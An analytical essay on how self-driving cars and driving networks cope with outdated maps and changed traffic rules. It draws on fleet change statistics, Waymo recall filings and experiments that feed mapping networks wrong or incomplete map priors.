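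Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a list of plausible answers when they are unsure. They construct two situations with identical old data and identical new inputs, but different right answers for some of those inputs. A method without labels for the new inputs can't tell the situations apart, so if its lists have to be reliable in both, they will be longer than necessary in one. For a driving system that doesn't know which way traffic runs on Crediton Road, a reliable list would have to include both directions, which wouldn't help the planner.

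The proof applies when nothing limits how inputs and right answers may change. Han and colleagues stress that it doesn't rule out guarantees for covariate shift or other restricted changes. But assuming a covariate shift means assuming that the rules haven't changed, so a developer can't use that assumption to check whether they have. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024), a theoretical paper on distribution shift, gives a simple example with two ways of reducing the data to a single feature. Unlabelled new data can't show which one to use, however much of it there is, because the only difference is in how the new data is labelled.

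The system needs information about the right answers. It can get this from outcomes, such as a fine or an oncoming car in what used to be the correct lane, or from corrections, such as a supervising driver taking over at the same junction every day. Somebody can also tell the developer the new rule.

Learning from examples can be slow. By Han and colleagues' formula, a labelled check with two possible responses needs at least 42 labelled examples of a response before it can leave that response off the list, if the target is 90% reliability for each response and 95% confidence in the result. Halving the permitted error roughly quadruples that number. A developer who knew that the traffic order existed could get the rule directly from a copy of it.

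Corrections and errors are also ambiguous signs that a road or its rules have changed. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, warn that a model's error rate is only loosely linked to real changes in the right answers, and that the link depends heavily on the type of model. Takeovers at a junction may increase because of low sun or a dirty camera. And if a model already waits at every red light, its error rate won't rise when a city bans turning on red.

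### A ban on turning right at red lights

In most of the United States, drivers may turn right at a red light after stopping and giving way to anyone crossing. Rosenthal (2026), in *Right turn on red laws and what they mean for cyclists*, says that this is legal at almost every intersection in the country and that a city has to post a sign or signal wherever it bans the turn.

A ban with signs does change the scene. For a model that has learned the "No Turn on Red" sign, the ban is a covariate shift, because the sign appears more often but the right response to it is still to wait. If the car turns anyway, the likely cause is poor perception. San Francisco is adding these signs in phases. Streetsblog San Francisco's *No Turn on Red* (2026) reports that the next phase will bring the total to 600 intersections by summer 2027, while the turn will stay legal at about 600 others with traffic lights.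 A car there has to read each sign or carry an up-to-date list of the intersections with bans.

Atlanta may have come closer to a pure concept shift. According to WSB-TV's *City hopes new ‘No Turn on Red’ signs will help lower number* (2026), a ban on turning on red in parts of the city took effect at the end of 2025, but signs started going up only in the months before the 2026 World Cup. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta turn ban* dates the ban earlier, to more than a year before workers finished installing the signs. By either account, the ban was in effect for months while many junctions looked the same as before.

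Suppose a model learned to drive in Atlanta before the ban. Developers test it on 1,000 images of red lights with a clear crossing and no sign, where the correct response is to stop and then turn, and it gets 950 right. After the ban, the model gives the same images the same confidence scores, and Garg and colleagues' method would still estimate 95% accuracy. But all 950 turns are now illegal, so the true accuracy is at most 5%.

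This example assumes that the ban applied before the signs went up. If Rosenthal's account of the signing requirement holds in Atlanta, drivers may have been free to turn at an unmarked junction until its sign arrived. The reports mention no fines in the period between the ban and the signs. CBS News' *Atlanta rolls out "No Turn on Red" signs to protect pedestrians* says that a citation can cost up to $265, but not when police could start issuing them. Whether Atlanta had a concept shift depends on when the ban took legal effect, which a camera can't detect.

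Other drivers' behaviour could be a partial clue to a ban. Where one is in force, more cars wait at red lights with a clear way ahead, so a system that records traffic over time receives different inputs. Streetsblog San Francisco, an advocacy outlet, cites a city transport agency figure that more than 90% of drivers obey the signs without enforcement.

Suppose that 80% of drivers whose way is clear turn on red where it is legal, and 10% do so where it is banned. Each driver who waits multiplies the odds of a ban by 4.5. If the software starts with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a ban, seeing five drivers wait during separate red lights raises it to about 65%. Five drivers in one queue would count for much less, because the first one blocks the rest.

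Before the signs go up, though, most drivers don't know about the ban and keep turning. On the same figures, each driver who turns is 8 to 1 evidence against a ban, so the software would grow more confident in the old rule. Some drivers may keep turning even after the signs go up. One pedestrian told WSB-TV that many Atlanta drivers were ignoring them. And if many of the cars on the road run the same outdated model, each car's illegal turns will count as evidence for the others that turning is allowed.

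A car that is unsure whether it may turn on red can safely wait for green at every red light. Waiting is legal with or without a ban, and it only causes delay. On Crediton Road, no direction of travel was legal under both rules, so a car unsure which rule applied would have had to avoid the road.

### From satellite navigation to self-driving cars

A satnav gives directions from a stored map without indicating how old the map is. Drivers have followed such directions onto roads that had changed, and some may have died as a result. A self-driving car also relies on stored information, in its maps and its weights, so it too can act confidently on a road that has changed.

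The argument shows that this can happen, but not how often it will happen or how much harm it will do. We can't take those figures from the satnav accidents, because they involved a different machine.

The two cases still share some features. The record stays wrong until somebody discovers the change and reports it. It is also right nearly all the time, so drivers and engineers have good reason to rely on it. The risk is greatest where nothing at the scene shows that the record is wrong, such as at an unlit bridge with no barrier or on a one-way street between signs.

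The clearest difference between a self-driving car and a satnav is that the car has sensors, while the satnav detects little more than its own position. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, based much of his defence of maps on this difference in Robohub's *Robocars driving when the map is wrong* (2015). He pointed out that what a car's sensors detect always differs from its map, because the map doesn't show other cars and pedestrians. Software that can avoid those can also avoid a traffic cone that isn't on the map. In his view, the car can already detect where it must not go, and the hard part is working out where it should go once the lanes have moved. Sensors would probably have helped at the Greenside Lane steps, which were solid and visible. A missing section of bridge is harder to detect, since the car has to recognise that there is no road surface. Sensors can't help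 with a new rule if nothing in the scene shows it.

A self-driving car may have no driver to overrule it. In Eagle, Idaho, a driver who saw the "no left turn" sign could ignore the GPS. Losing this check matters less where drivers perform it badly, and the satnav accidents show that they often do at night or in unfamiliar places. Drivers help most when they have to interpret evidence such as a resident waving from the pavement or a handwritten notice taped to a barrier.

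The same error can also repeat across a whole fleet, because cars with the same map and the same model tend to make the same choice at the same junction every time. Human drivers who share a faulty map respond to it differently, and some know the street. An error that affects only one junction in 10,000 could still happen hundreds of times a day if that junction is outside a busy station.

Central control also makes errors faster to correct. An operator that learns of a closed road can remove it from every connected car's routes at once, while a satnav with quarterly releases has to wait for the next one. But this saves time only after somebody has found the error, and an unannounced rule change may go unnoticed for months.

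A satnav has no close equivalent to a neural network's learned habits. A mapmaker can search a database for every one-way order more than five years old and send someone to check, but a developer can't list the network's habits by age. The developer therefore has no simple way to give each habit its own survival function and let confidence in it decline.

### The case for driving with a map that may be wrong

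Templeton argued, in reply to people who thought cars should drive by looking, as humans do on a new road, that even a car able to do this would drive better with a map. A mapmaker can combine scans from different lanes and directions, identify parked cars because they move from one day to the next, process the data on far more powerful computers, have people review anything doubtful, and test the result with another drive. The drawbacks are the cost of this work and the map's occasional errors, which are mostly due to construction.

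He expected that error to matter little, because it would affect only the first connected car to reach an unreported change. That car would report the problem and upload its scans, and staff would correct the map within minutes. If the car couldn't find its way, a passenger could point to the right path on a screen. If there was no passenger, a remote helper could draw a path for the next 100 metres.

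Templeton illustrated this with hypothetical numbers. Templeton assumed that road authorities log 99% of construction zones in advance, that 90% of the first cars to reach the remaining 1% have a passenger, and that 99% of the empty cars have a data connection. That leaves one zone in 100,000 where the first car has no warning, no passenger and no connection. If the car can handle the changed road 99.9% of the time, it would have to give up and stop in one zone in 100 million. In perhaps half of those cases, it would stop in the lane.

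He made clear that all of these figures are assumptions and invited readers to change them. He argued that even if cars handled only half of the changed zones, they would block roads less often than crashes and breakdowns do. Multiplying the figures treats them as independent, but the rare conditions may occur together more often than that, because a remote rural road could easily have both unlogged roadworks and no mobile signal.

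A larger weakness is that Templeton's final number includes only cars that detect a problem. A car that relies on an outdated map and doesn't detect the change won't stop, call for help or send a report, so the next car arrives with the same map and can make the same error. If cars failed to detect the change in one unlogged zone out of ten, the old map would mislead them in one zone in 1,000, which is 100,000 times as often as his cars pull over. The one-in-ten figure is also invented, but it shows how heavily his conclusion depends on cars detecting changes.

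Lambert and Hays raise the opposing concern that maps are built as if the world were static. Checking a map against the road is hard even for people, because one urban scene can contain dozens of lane boundaries, crossings and other elements. They note that several researchers have questioned whether HD maps can work in the long term and have turned to driving without them.

Lambert and Hays want cars to keep the stored map and check it constantly. A car that builds its map as it drives can't map anything hidden from its sensors, and in 2021 they considered producing detailed lane maps automatically an unsolved problem. In the lane example, their approach means setting the prior below 100%, so that enough contrary readings can overturn the map.

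A car without an HD map still relies on knowledge stored in its model's weights, which can also be out of date. If the model learned to turn on red, it would keep doing so after a ban that wasn't posted on signs.

Templeton proposed a government database of every road sign, with a law that no sign takes effect, at least for self-driving cars, until someone has entered it. A car with a current copy could then never break a rule by missing a new sign. But if a worker put up a "No Turn on Red" sign and forgot to enter it, pedestrians would step out expecting every car to wait, while driverless cars could still legally turn.

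## What vehicles in service show about changing roads

Templeton had to guess how often a self-driving car would reach a road that no longer matched its map. In 2021, Lambert and Hays partly measured this using records from the test fleet of Argo AI, the self-driving company where they did the work. They wrote that nobody had previously tried to describe how often such changes occur or what form they take.

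### How often lanes and crosswalks change

Lambert and Hays divided the maps of six US cities into 30-by-30-metre tiles and counted the tiles where the lane layout or a crosswalk changed within five months. One panel of reviewers identified the changes, another confirmed them, and a third described them. The main count includes only tiles that the fleet visited at least five times, because a change is easy to miss on a street that cars rarely pass.

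| City | Changed tiles per 1,000 in five months | Chance that a 10 km route crosses one |
|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 6.8 | 90% |
| Detroit | 5.6 | 85% |
| Washington, D.C. | 4.6 | 78% |
| Miami | 3.8 | 72% |
| Austin | 0.9 | 26% |
| Palo Alto | 0.7 | 21% |

The last column, calculated from their rates, is the chance that a car whose map is exactly five months old crosses at least one changed tile on a 10 km route. Such a route passes through about 333 tiles. If each tile has a probability p of having changed, independently of the others, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)^333. For Pittsburgh, that is 1 − 0.9932^333, or about 90%.

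In practice, changed tiles cluster. A city that repaints a road usually alters several neighbouring tiles at once, and Lambert and Hays observed that lane changes often extend over tens or hundreds of metres. The Pittsburgh route would cross 2.3 changed tiles on average. If we assume, for illustration, that these come in runs of five, the route would cross only 0.45 separate changes on average, and the chance of crossing any would fall to about 36%. In Palo Alto, it would fall to about 5%.

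The same formula gives a rough limit on the age of a map. To keep the chance of meeting a change on a 10 km route below 10%, an operator in Pittsburgh would need a map no more than about a week old if tiles changed independently, or five weeks old if they changed in runs of five. In Palo Alto, the limits would be about ten weeks and 11 months. An operator that surveyed both cities on the same schedule would either waste money in Palo Alto or leave outdated entries in the Pittsburgh map.

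Some of these changes matter more to a car than others. Examples in the collection include a three-lane road converted to two lanes, a crosswalk whose paint had gone, and an intersection narrowed with new paint and bollards. A car whose map still shows the crosswalk may slow down for no reason, while one whose map still shows the third lane may plan a path through it and then have to correct the plan using its sensors.

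### What the tile counts leave out

Lambert and Hays studied permanent changes and left out temporary ones, such as lanes closed with cones, which they say are far more frequent in cities. They argued that a car's object detection should handle temporary changes. They also left out changes to traffic signs, so the new "no left turn" sign in Eagle, Idaho, would not count, although removing the centre line of Broad Street in Pittsburgh would. The rates are therefore a poor measure of how often traffic rules change.

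Even for lanes and crosswalks, the counts are probably somewhat low, because reviewers could find only changes that the cars had recorded. When Lambert and Hays included every tile that the fleet had visited at least once, Pittsburgh's rate fell from 6.8 to 5.2 per 1,000. Missed changes on rarely visited streets could explain the drop, though quiet streets may also change less.

The rates apply only to urban streets. Argo's cars collected the data between May 2020 and March 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the amount of roadwork may have been unusual. There seems to be no newer public count from a fleet.

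### How often a car meets a change

The chance of encountering a changed road also depends on how quickly the operator corrects its map. Lambert and Hays estimated that cars across the whole fleet entered a changed tile about once in 18,124 tile visits. At 30 metres per tile, that is about once every 544 km, so fewer than 2% of 10 km routes would include a change.

This is far below the 21% to 90% in the table, which describes a car that has gone five months without a map update. Argo kept updating its maps while it collected the data, which probably explains a large part of the difference. The paper doesn't say whether a changed tile was counted again each time another car entered it, so the two figures can't show exactly how much the updates helped.

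Rare encounters add up across a fleet. If 4,000 cars each drove 200 km a day and met changes at the Argo rate, together they would enter a changed tile about 1,500 times a day. Lambert and Hays applied their rate to the 3.225 trillion miles that people drive in the United States each year and estimated about 9.5 billion encounters a year.

They call this an upper bound because they assume that highways change as often as city streets. It is an upper bound only for lane and crosswalk changes, since it leaves out roadworks and new signs. It counts encounters with changes, most of which would presumably cause no harm.

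### Other estimates of change

For navigation maps, *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) cites a TomTom figure that 15% of roads change in some way each year. This figure and the fleet's rates, which come to about 1.6% of tiles a year in Pittsburgh and 0.17% in Palo Alto, aren't directly comparable, because a road is longer than a tile and "in some way" could include a new name or speed limit.

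A 300-metre street covers ten tiles. If tiles changed independently, about 15% of such streets would have a changed tile within a year at Pittsburgh's rate, and fewer than 2% at Palo Alto's. The Pittsburgh result matches TomTom's figure, but the match depends on the street length chosen, so it doesn't confirm the figure. It does show that the two sets of numbers needn't conflict. TomTom sells map updates, which gives it a commercial interest in a high estimate.

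*Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery* (2021) cites an estimate that the United States builds 30,000 km of roads each year. That is only about 0.5% of the country's road network, but the estimate leaves out changes to existing roads, such as the one on Broad Street.

The paper argues that keeping maps current is now a bigger problem than adding roads that were never mapped. Its evidence is a 2015 study of OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map. In 154 of 233 countries and territories, OpenStreetMap contained a greater length of road than the CIA World Factbook listed. This is good evidence of wide coverage, but total length can't show whether every road is included, and it doesn't cover speed limits or permitted turns.

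### Speed limits in ordinary cars

Drivers of ordinary cars also rely on stored speed limits. Since July 2024, the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars. These systems get the speed limit from camera images, a stored map or both, and warn the driver or ease off the accelerator when the car exceeds it. The driver can override them.

The EU's Delegated Regulation 2021/1958 sets the technical requirements for intelligent speed assistance systems, including a test on real roads. The system must identify the correct speed limit over at least 90% of the total distance, and over at least 80% on each type of road. A car that only just passed could show the wrong limit for 1 km of a 10 km trip.

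That 10% allowance covers every kind of error. A camera may misread a dirty sign or apply a slip road's limit to the motorway beside it, and a map may contain a limit that has since changed. The allowance has no separate figure for errors caused by outdated information. The test is also done for vehicle approval, so it doesn't measure how well the system will perform years later, when more limits have changed.

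A camera can correct some outdated map entries. If a council lowers a speed limit and puts up new signs, the camera can read them even if the map still has the old limit. But when the car turns into a side street with no sign, the software may have to rely on the map.

On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered the default speed limit on restricted roads, which are mostly streets with street lighting in built-up areas, from 30 to 20 mph. This changed the limit on about a third of Welsh roads by length. By comparison, fewer than 1% of the tiles in Pittsburgh changed in five months. An average rate of change can't be used to predict a single legal decision on this scale.

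Street lights show a driver that the default limit applies, so authorities don't normally repeat it on signs. A car entering a Welsh village from a faster road could read the new 20 mph sign at the edge, but a car starting from a house inside the village might pass no speed limit sign at all. If its software had a built-in rule that lit streets without speed limit signs were 30 mph, that rule was wrong from 17 September.

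The same rule was still right in England, where the default stayed at 30 mph. A lit street can look the same on both sides of the border but have a different default limit, so the Welsh change is a clear example of concept shift. The software has to include the new rule and detect which country the car is in.

A developer couldn't change every 30 mph limit to 20 mph, because councils could keep some roads at 30. The new limits also needed a start date in the map, so that a car wouldn't apply them in August or keep using the old ones after the change. With quarterly map releases, a car last updated just before the change could have kept the old limits until mid-December.

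Such a car would have displayed a 30 mph limit in a 20 mph area, and its speed assistance wouldn't have warned a driver doing 28 mph. If the camera had read a 20 mph sign on the way in, the system might have avoided the error. Only road tests in Wales at the time could have shown how many cars got the limit wrong and for how long.

### Waymo's June 2026 recall

A driver using a speed-assistance system can notice a wrong limit and ignore it, but the taxis operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, have no human driver. In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems because the cars could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed.

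Waymo's account appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. It lists 13 entries into construction zones:

| Date in 2026 | Place | Entries | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
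| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction |

The recall covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver. All of them had the defect, but far fewer entered a construction zone. The filing doesn't give the number of freeway trips or construction zones that the cars handled correctly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

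Waymo says its cars entered the construction zones because the software put too much weight on avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or" didn't recognise the zone. With the first fault, a car may recognise that a lane is closed and still enter it to avoid something else. This wording doesn't specify which fault occurred in which car, and the form's separate space for the cause is blank.

After the April entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures that included better awareness of closures. Those measures didn't prevent the seven entries in May, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. Its Safety Board decided on the recall on 8 June. The version of the filing that NHTSA received on 17 June described the fix only in general terms.

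The amended version of 2 July gives more detail. According to NHTSA, Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, all its vehicles capable of driverless operation had the update. The software improves recognition of freeway construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, slows the car when it may be inside one, and improves the response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo separately changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and give cars more remote help if they enter one.

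### Did old map data play a part?

The filing doesn't mention map data. In Phoenix, though, the construction was planned, and the cars drove onto ramps that would normally have been open. If Waymo's stored road data still showed a closed ramp as open, a car could have planned a route onto it. The car would then have depended on its sensors to recognise the closure signs.

The software may instead have failed to act on a closure that Waymo already had in its data. The filing doesn't include the evidence that would settle this, such as the map version in each car, the time each closure began and whether a notice had reached Waymo.

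In April, Waymo promised better awareness of freeway closures, and in its final remedy it described a better way to identify planned construction zones. These changes suggest that its advance information about closures had gaps, but they can't establish the cause, because a company may add better closure data as a safeguard even if the original fault was in recognition.

An outdated map is a weaker explanation for the seven Bay Area entries. The cars drove between cones that marked the closure, so their sensors had evidence of it whatever the map showed. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that a passenger in another Waymo, which drove through a construction zone in May, also described signs and lights at the scene. The passenger's account doesn't prove that the software detected them, but it does mean that a current map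 was not the only way to avoid the mistake.

It is also unclear whether a missing closure counts as outdated knowledge. Lambert and Hays would leave temporary closures to the car's sensors, while the layered map that Wijaya and colleagues describe stores them in a layer that changes over hours. If Waymo's map was supposed to include closures, it was out of date when one was missing. If it contained only permanent roads, the omission was correct and the driving system failed to recognise the closure.

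### The entries in November

Despite the June fix, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California, in November 2026. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways on 11 November. CBS News reports that the DMV also cited a Waymo that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

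The DMV required proof that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it would allow driverless freeway trips again. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the order didn't cover.

Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these events. The earlier changes weren't enough, since cars entered closed lanes again, but these events don't show whether the remaining weakness was in the closure data, the recognition of closures or the choice of path.

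### Other fleet incidents

The filings and news reports on Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls do not attribute any incident to an outdated map or traffic rule, and several describe a different fault.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into a flooded lane in San Antonio, Texas. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the company then reviewed similar cases and recalled about 3,800 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads a car could detect a potentially impassable flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Although a flood makes a map temporarily wrong about which roads are open, this defect was in the car's response to a hazard it could detect.

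Waymo's temporary fix included updated vehicle maps, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). An operator can use a map update to keep cars away from a problem that the map didn't cause, which is another reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from the closure data in the June remedy.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus in September 2025, then moved on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to, but not including, the 5 November release. The filing therefore ties the defect to a recent software release rather than a change in school bus law, which makes it nearly the opposite of a problem caused by an outdated rule.

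Replacing that software may not have been enough. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the fix had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic. A Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. The car reportedly had difficulty keeping track of the officer. An officer's hand signals temporarily replace the usual rules at an intersection, and no stored map could include them.

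An earlier Waymo recall did involve the map. According to Claims Journal, the recall concerned how the cars detected and responded to poles and similar permanent objects. It followed a 2024 crash in which a driverless Waymo hit a telephone pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo corrected the software and added a hard road edge to its map, which had been incomplete rather than outdated.

Recall records are a poor source of evidence about outdated maps. NHTSA files the flood recall under a component category for self-driving electrical systems, which doesn't separate map data from perception or planning. Companies also write their own descriptions of the defect. When an operator finds one wrong lane or closure, it can correct the map remotely, perhaps without filing a recall.

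## Experiments that give learned systems an old map

In an experiment, researchers choose the map, so they can show a network the same road with a correct map, a wrong map and no map, and compare the results. Waymo's recall filings don't record which map each car was using.

Most of these experiments test online map construction, in which a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and crosswalks around the car as it drives. In *NavMapFusion*, Monninger, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave such a network an ordinary navigation map as a prior to combine with camera images. They took the map from OpenStreetMap and kept only the lines that mark the course of each road.

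### How a network combines a map with camera images

One part of the network turns images from six cameras into a grid that represents the ground around the car from above. Another part turns each road line on the navigation map into a list of numbers. A decoder then draws the detailed map from the grid and these lists.

The decoder uses diffusion, a technique that starts with random lines and corrects them in steps. To train it, the researchers take a correct detailed map and mix it with random noise:

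noisy map = √a × correct map + √(1 − a) × noise

The lines are nearly right when a is close to 1 and almost entirely random when a is close to 0. The network learns to estimate the noise so that it can remove it. On the road it has no correct map to start from, so it begins with pure noise and removes some at each step. The main tests used five steps.

At each step, the decoder compares each line it is drawing with all the lines on the navigation map and gives the map lines weights that add up to 100%. It adds the weighted average of the map lines to its description of the line it is drawing, and then uses the camera grid. Monninger and colleagues compare this order to Bayesian updating, with the map as the prior.

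The network learns from its training examples how much weight to give the map. If the maps in those examples are all correct, it has little chance to learn when to disregard one.

### What a correct map adds

The researchers used nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 short drives in Boston and Singapore, and tested the network on streets that were not in its training data. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100%. A drawn line counts as correct if it lies within a set distance of the real one, and the main test used limits of 1, 1.5 and 2 metres. The score reflects both the share of drawn lines that are correct and the share of real lines that the network found. It is averaged over the three limits and over dividers, road edges and crosswalks.

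For an area of 100 by 50 metres with the car in the middle, the network scored 26.6% with the navigation map, and the same design scored 22.4% without one. The score for road edges improved most, from 22.2% to 29.0%, while the score for lane dividers rose only from 21.6% to 22.8%. A line along a road helps to locate the road and its junctions but gives little information about the number of lanes.

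Monninger and colleagues argue that diffusion suits outdated maps because a conflict between the map and the cameras resembles noise, which the network has learned to remove. Adding a correct map raised the score of their best diffusion version by 4.8 points, to 27.2%, and the score of a design without diffusion by 3.2 points, from 22.9% to 26.1%. They don't report how the design without diffusion performs with wrong maps, so they haven't shown that diffusion is better at discarding outdated entries.

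The researchers also trained the 27.2% version with the camera grid blanked out in 30% of cases, which pushed the network to use the map more. That helps when the map is right, but it could prepare the network poorly for an outdated one. The tests with wrong maps start from the 26.6% version, which didn't have this training.

### What a wrong map does

Monninger and colleagues imitated an outdated map by deleting road lines at random. The network's score fell as more lines were deleted, and once more than 70% were missing, it was lower than with no map. The network may have treated the empty parts of the map as evidence that no road was there.

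Deleting lines from a map imitates one made before new roads opened. The maps of Greenside Lane and the Snow Creek bridge had the opposite problem because they showed routes that were no longer there.

In a harsher test, the researchers gave the network the map of a different place. In one version, the map came from a random spot in the area, where there might be no road near the car. In the other, it came from a different point on a recorded drive, so it showed a car on a real road. They then retrained the network with a wrong map in 10% of the examples and repeated each test.

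| Wrong map used | Usual training, correct map | Usual training, wrong map | Retrained, correct map | Retrained, wrong map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot | 26.6% | 20.1% | 25.9% | 24.4% |
| Another point on a recorded drive | 26.6% | 17.8% | 24.7% | 24.0% |

The original network scored 22.4% with no map and did worse with either wrong map. The more plausible map, which showed another real street, did more harm than the one with no road under the car. A missing road is easy to recognise as an error, but the only way to detect a map of the wrong street is to compare it with the images.

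Monninger and colleagues describe these as localisation errors, in which the car's estimate of its position is wrong. They are much more severe than the errors in most outdated maps, which are accurate except in a few places.

Retraining lowers the score by 1.9 points when the map is right and raises it by 6.2 points when the map shows another street. If a developer averages the two scores according to how often each case occurs, the retrained network scores higher only if the map is wrong more than 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 6.2), or about 23%, of the time. In Argo's records, fewer than 1% of Pittsburgh tiles changed in five months. A developer who looked only at the average would therefore train on correct maps and accept much lower scores at the few places that had changed, where mistakes may be most dangerous.

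The retrained network also seems to benefit little from the map. Its scores with the right and wrong streets differ by only 0.7 points, down from 8.8 before retraining, which suggests that it became robust mainly by relying less on the map.

Training the network to handle milder map errors reduced its performance less. When the researchers deleted 10% of the road lines during training, the network coped better with missing lines and still scored well with a complete map. They also shifted the map by random distances. A network trained with typical shifts of one metre kept the full score, even in tests with typical shifts of up to three metres.

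### The road branch that the network left out

Monninger and colleagues warn that their network can rely too heavily on the map and leave out roads that the sensors can detect. Their example is a night scene in which a road branches off to the left ahead of the car. The navigation map lacked this branch, and the network didn't draw it.

The example only weakly supports the warning about over-reliance. The paper calls the junction "barely visible", and the version without a map also missed the branch, so the missing map entry may have made no difference. In the same scene, the network with the map drew a barely visible road behind the car, which the map contained and the version without a map missed. This supports the paper's more modest conclusion that the network can draw a road only if the map or the cameras provide the information. The scores that fell below those of the network with no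 map are better evidence of over-reliance.

### How realistic the fake changes are

Researchers rarely have both an old map and a correct new one for the same camera recordings, so they alter correct maps. *Mind the map!*, which presented the MapEX system in 2023, did this with HD maps. To make a map "outdated", its researchers deleted half of the lane dividers and crosswalks, added false crosswalks and slightly warped the whole map. They added half as many false crosswalks as there were real ones left, so a map that began with 100 crosswalks ended with 50 real ones and 25 false ones.

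MapEX represents each line on the old map by 20 points. Each point enters the decoder as a query, a list of numbers that gives its position and the type of line. The decoder adjusts these queries using the camera images and has spare queries for lines that the old map lacks. During training, MapEX pairs each old line with the correct line it came from if the two are less than a metre apart on average. This teaches the network to keep old lines that are still nearly right.

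The network scored 61.4% with cameras alone and 85.9% with an "outdated" map. These scores are much higher than NavMapFusion's, partly because the area was smaller (60 by 30 metres) and some test streets also appeared in the training data.

The improvement is weaker evidence about real outdated maps than it seems. The fake changes left every road edge on the map, only slightly bent, while a real rebuilt junction could have new kerbs as well as new paint. MapEX scored 99.1% on road edges. Even without camera images, the network scored 73.3%, so the supposedly outdated map was a better source than the cameras.

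In *M3TR*, Immel, Fehler and colleagues (2024) object that real changes don't happen at random. A new cycle lane affects a whole group of neighbouring lines and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. Random edits can also contradict the scene in ways that real changes wouldn't. A false crosswalk might end at a wall, for example, and a network could learn to spot such oddities without learning to recognise when a real crosswalk has been removed. Immel and colleagues cite earlier work by Samuel Bateman and colleagues (2024), which found a significant gap between performance on artificial and real map changes.

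M3TR removes related parts of the map together, such as the lane the car is in or the whole road it is on. The network must infer the missing parts from its cameras and the rest of the map. Immel and colleagues score it only on the missing lines, because networks quickly learn to copy the lines they receive, which would inflate the score.

With the car's own lane removed from the map, M3TR scored 56.5% on a collection of drives from six US cities. MapEX, which Immel and colleagues had to rebuild because its code wasn't public, scored 52.2%. With the whole road removed, M3TR scored 55.0% and MapEX scored 51.9%. The network with no map scored 46.5%, but that score covers all lines and the others cover only the missing ones, so they aren't directly comparable.

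These tests have a more realistic pattern of change, but they make the task easier by assuming that another system has already found and deleted the outdated lines. M3TR never receives a false line, so they can't show whether it would copy one.

Immel and colleagues also trained one network on nine kinds of incomplete map. When tested without a map, it scored 47.9%, slightly above the 46.5% of a network that had never received one. They suspect that the varied maps had the same benefit as more varied training data. A similar effect could explain why Monninger and colleagues' retrained network still beat the version without a map when given the map of the wrong street.

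### When the network copies the map

A network can come to depend on a map that contains the lines it has to draw. Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *D2HDMap*, trained a network with a correct HD map and tested it on new streets. It scored 80.7% with the map and 38.4% without it. They describe this as shortcut learning, in which the network memorises the answers instead of learning to work them out from the images.

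They then tried a map of drivelines only, the paths that vehicles follow along each lane. A driveline isn't painted on the road, so the network can't copy it as a divider or a road edge. This network scored 44.8% with its map and 37.8% without. The simpler map made the network less dependent on its map but gave up most of the benefit of an accurate HD map. With cameras alone, the two networks performed about equally well.

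Displacing the drivelines could lower the score more than removing them. With random position errors of typically one metre, the score fell from 44.8% to 36.0%, below the 37.8% without the map, even though the network had trained with such errors. The errors also affected the system's record of what it had drawn earlier in the drive, which may explain part of the fall.

### Wrong routes given to driving models

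Errors in a map don't necessarily lead to poor driving. A missing crosswalk may not matter if the car never enters that street, but a single false lane ahead could matter a great deal. Studies of driving models come closer to testing how map errors affect driving, but they usually vary the route instead of the map.

Some models don't follow a correct route reliably. In *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Steiner and colleagues (2025) used recordings of cars approaching junctions and told driving models to turn in directions the human driver hadn't taken. Hydra-MDP, a leading planner that chooses among thousands of possible paths, failed to follow more than 30% of the commands. Its training had included only one command for each scene, so it could often predict the right path without using the command.

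Wu and colleagues added the alternative commands to the training data for their own planner. The planner then followed 87.6% of commands, up from 73.9%, but its general driving score fell from 91.4 to 88.0.

A planner that ignores commands might also ignore an outdated one, such as an instruction to enter Broad Street from the wrong end. Training it to follow commands could remove this accidental protection. Wu and colleagues didn't test that. All their commands were possible according to the map, so the planner never had to reject one. They also scored only four seconds of each planned path, in a simulation where other traffic didn't react.

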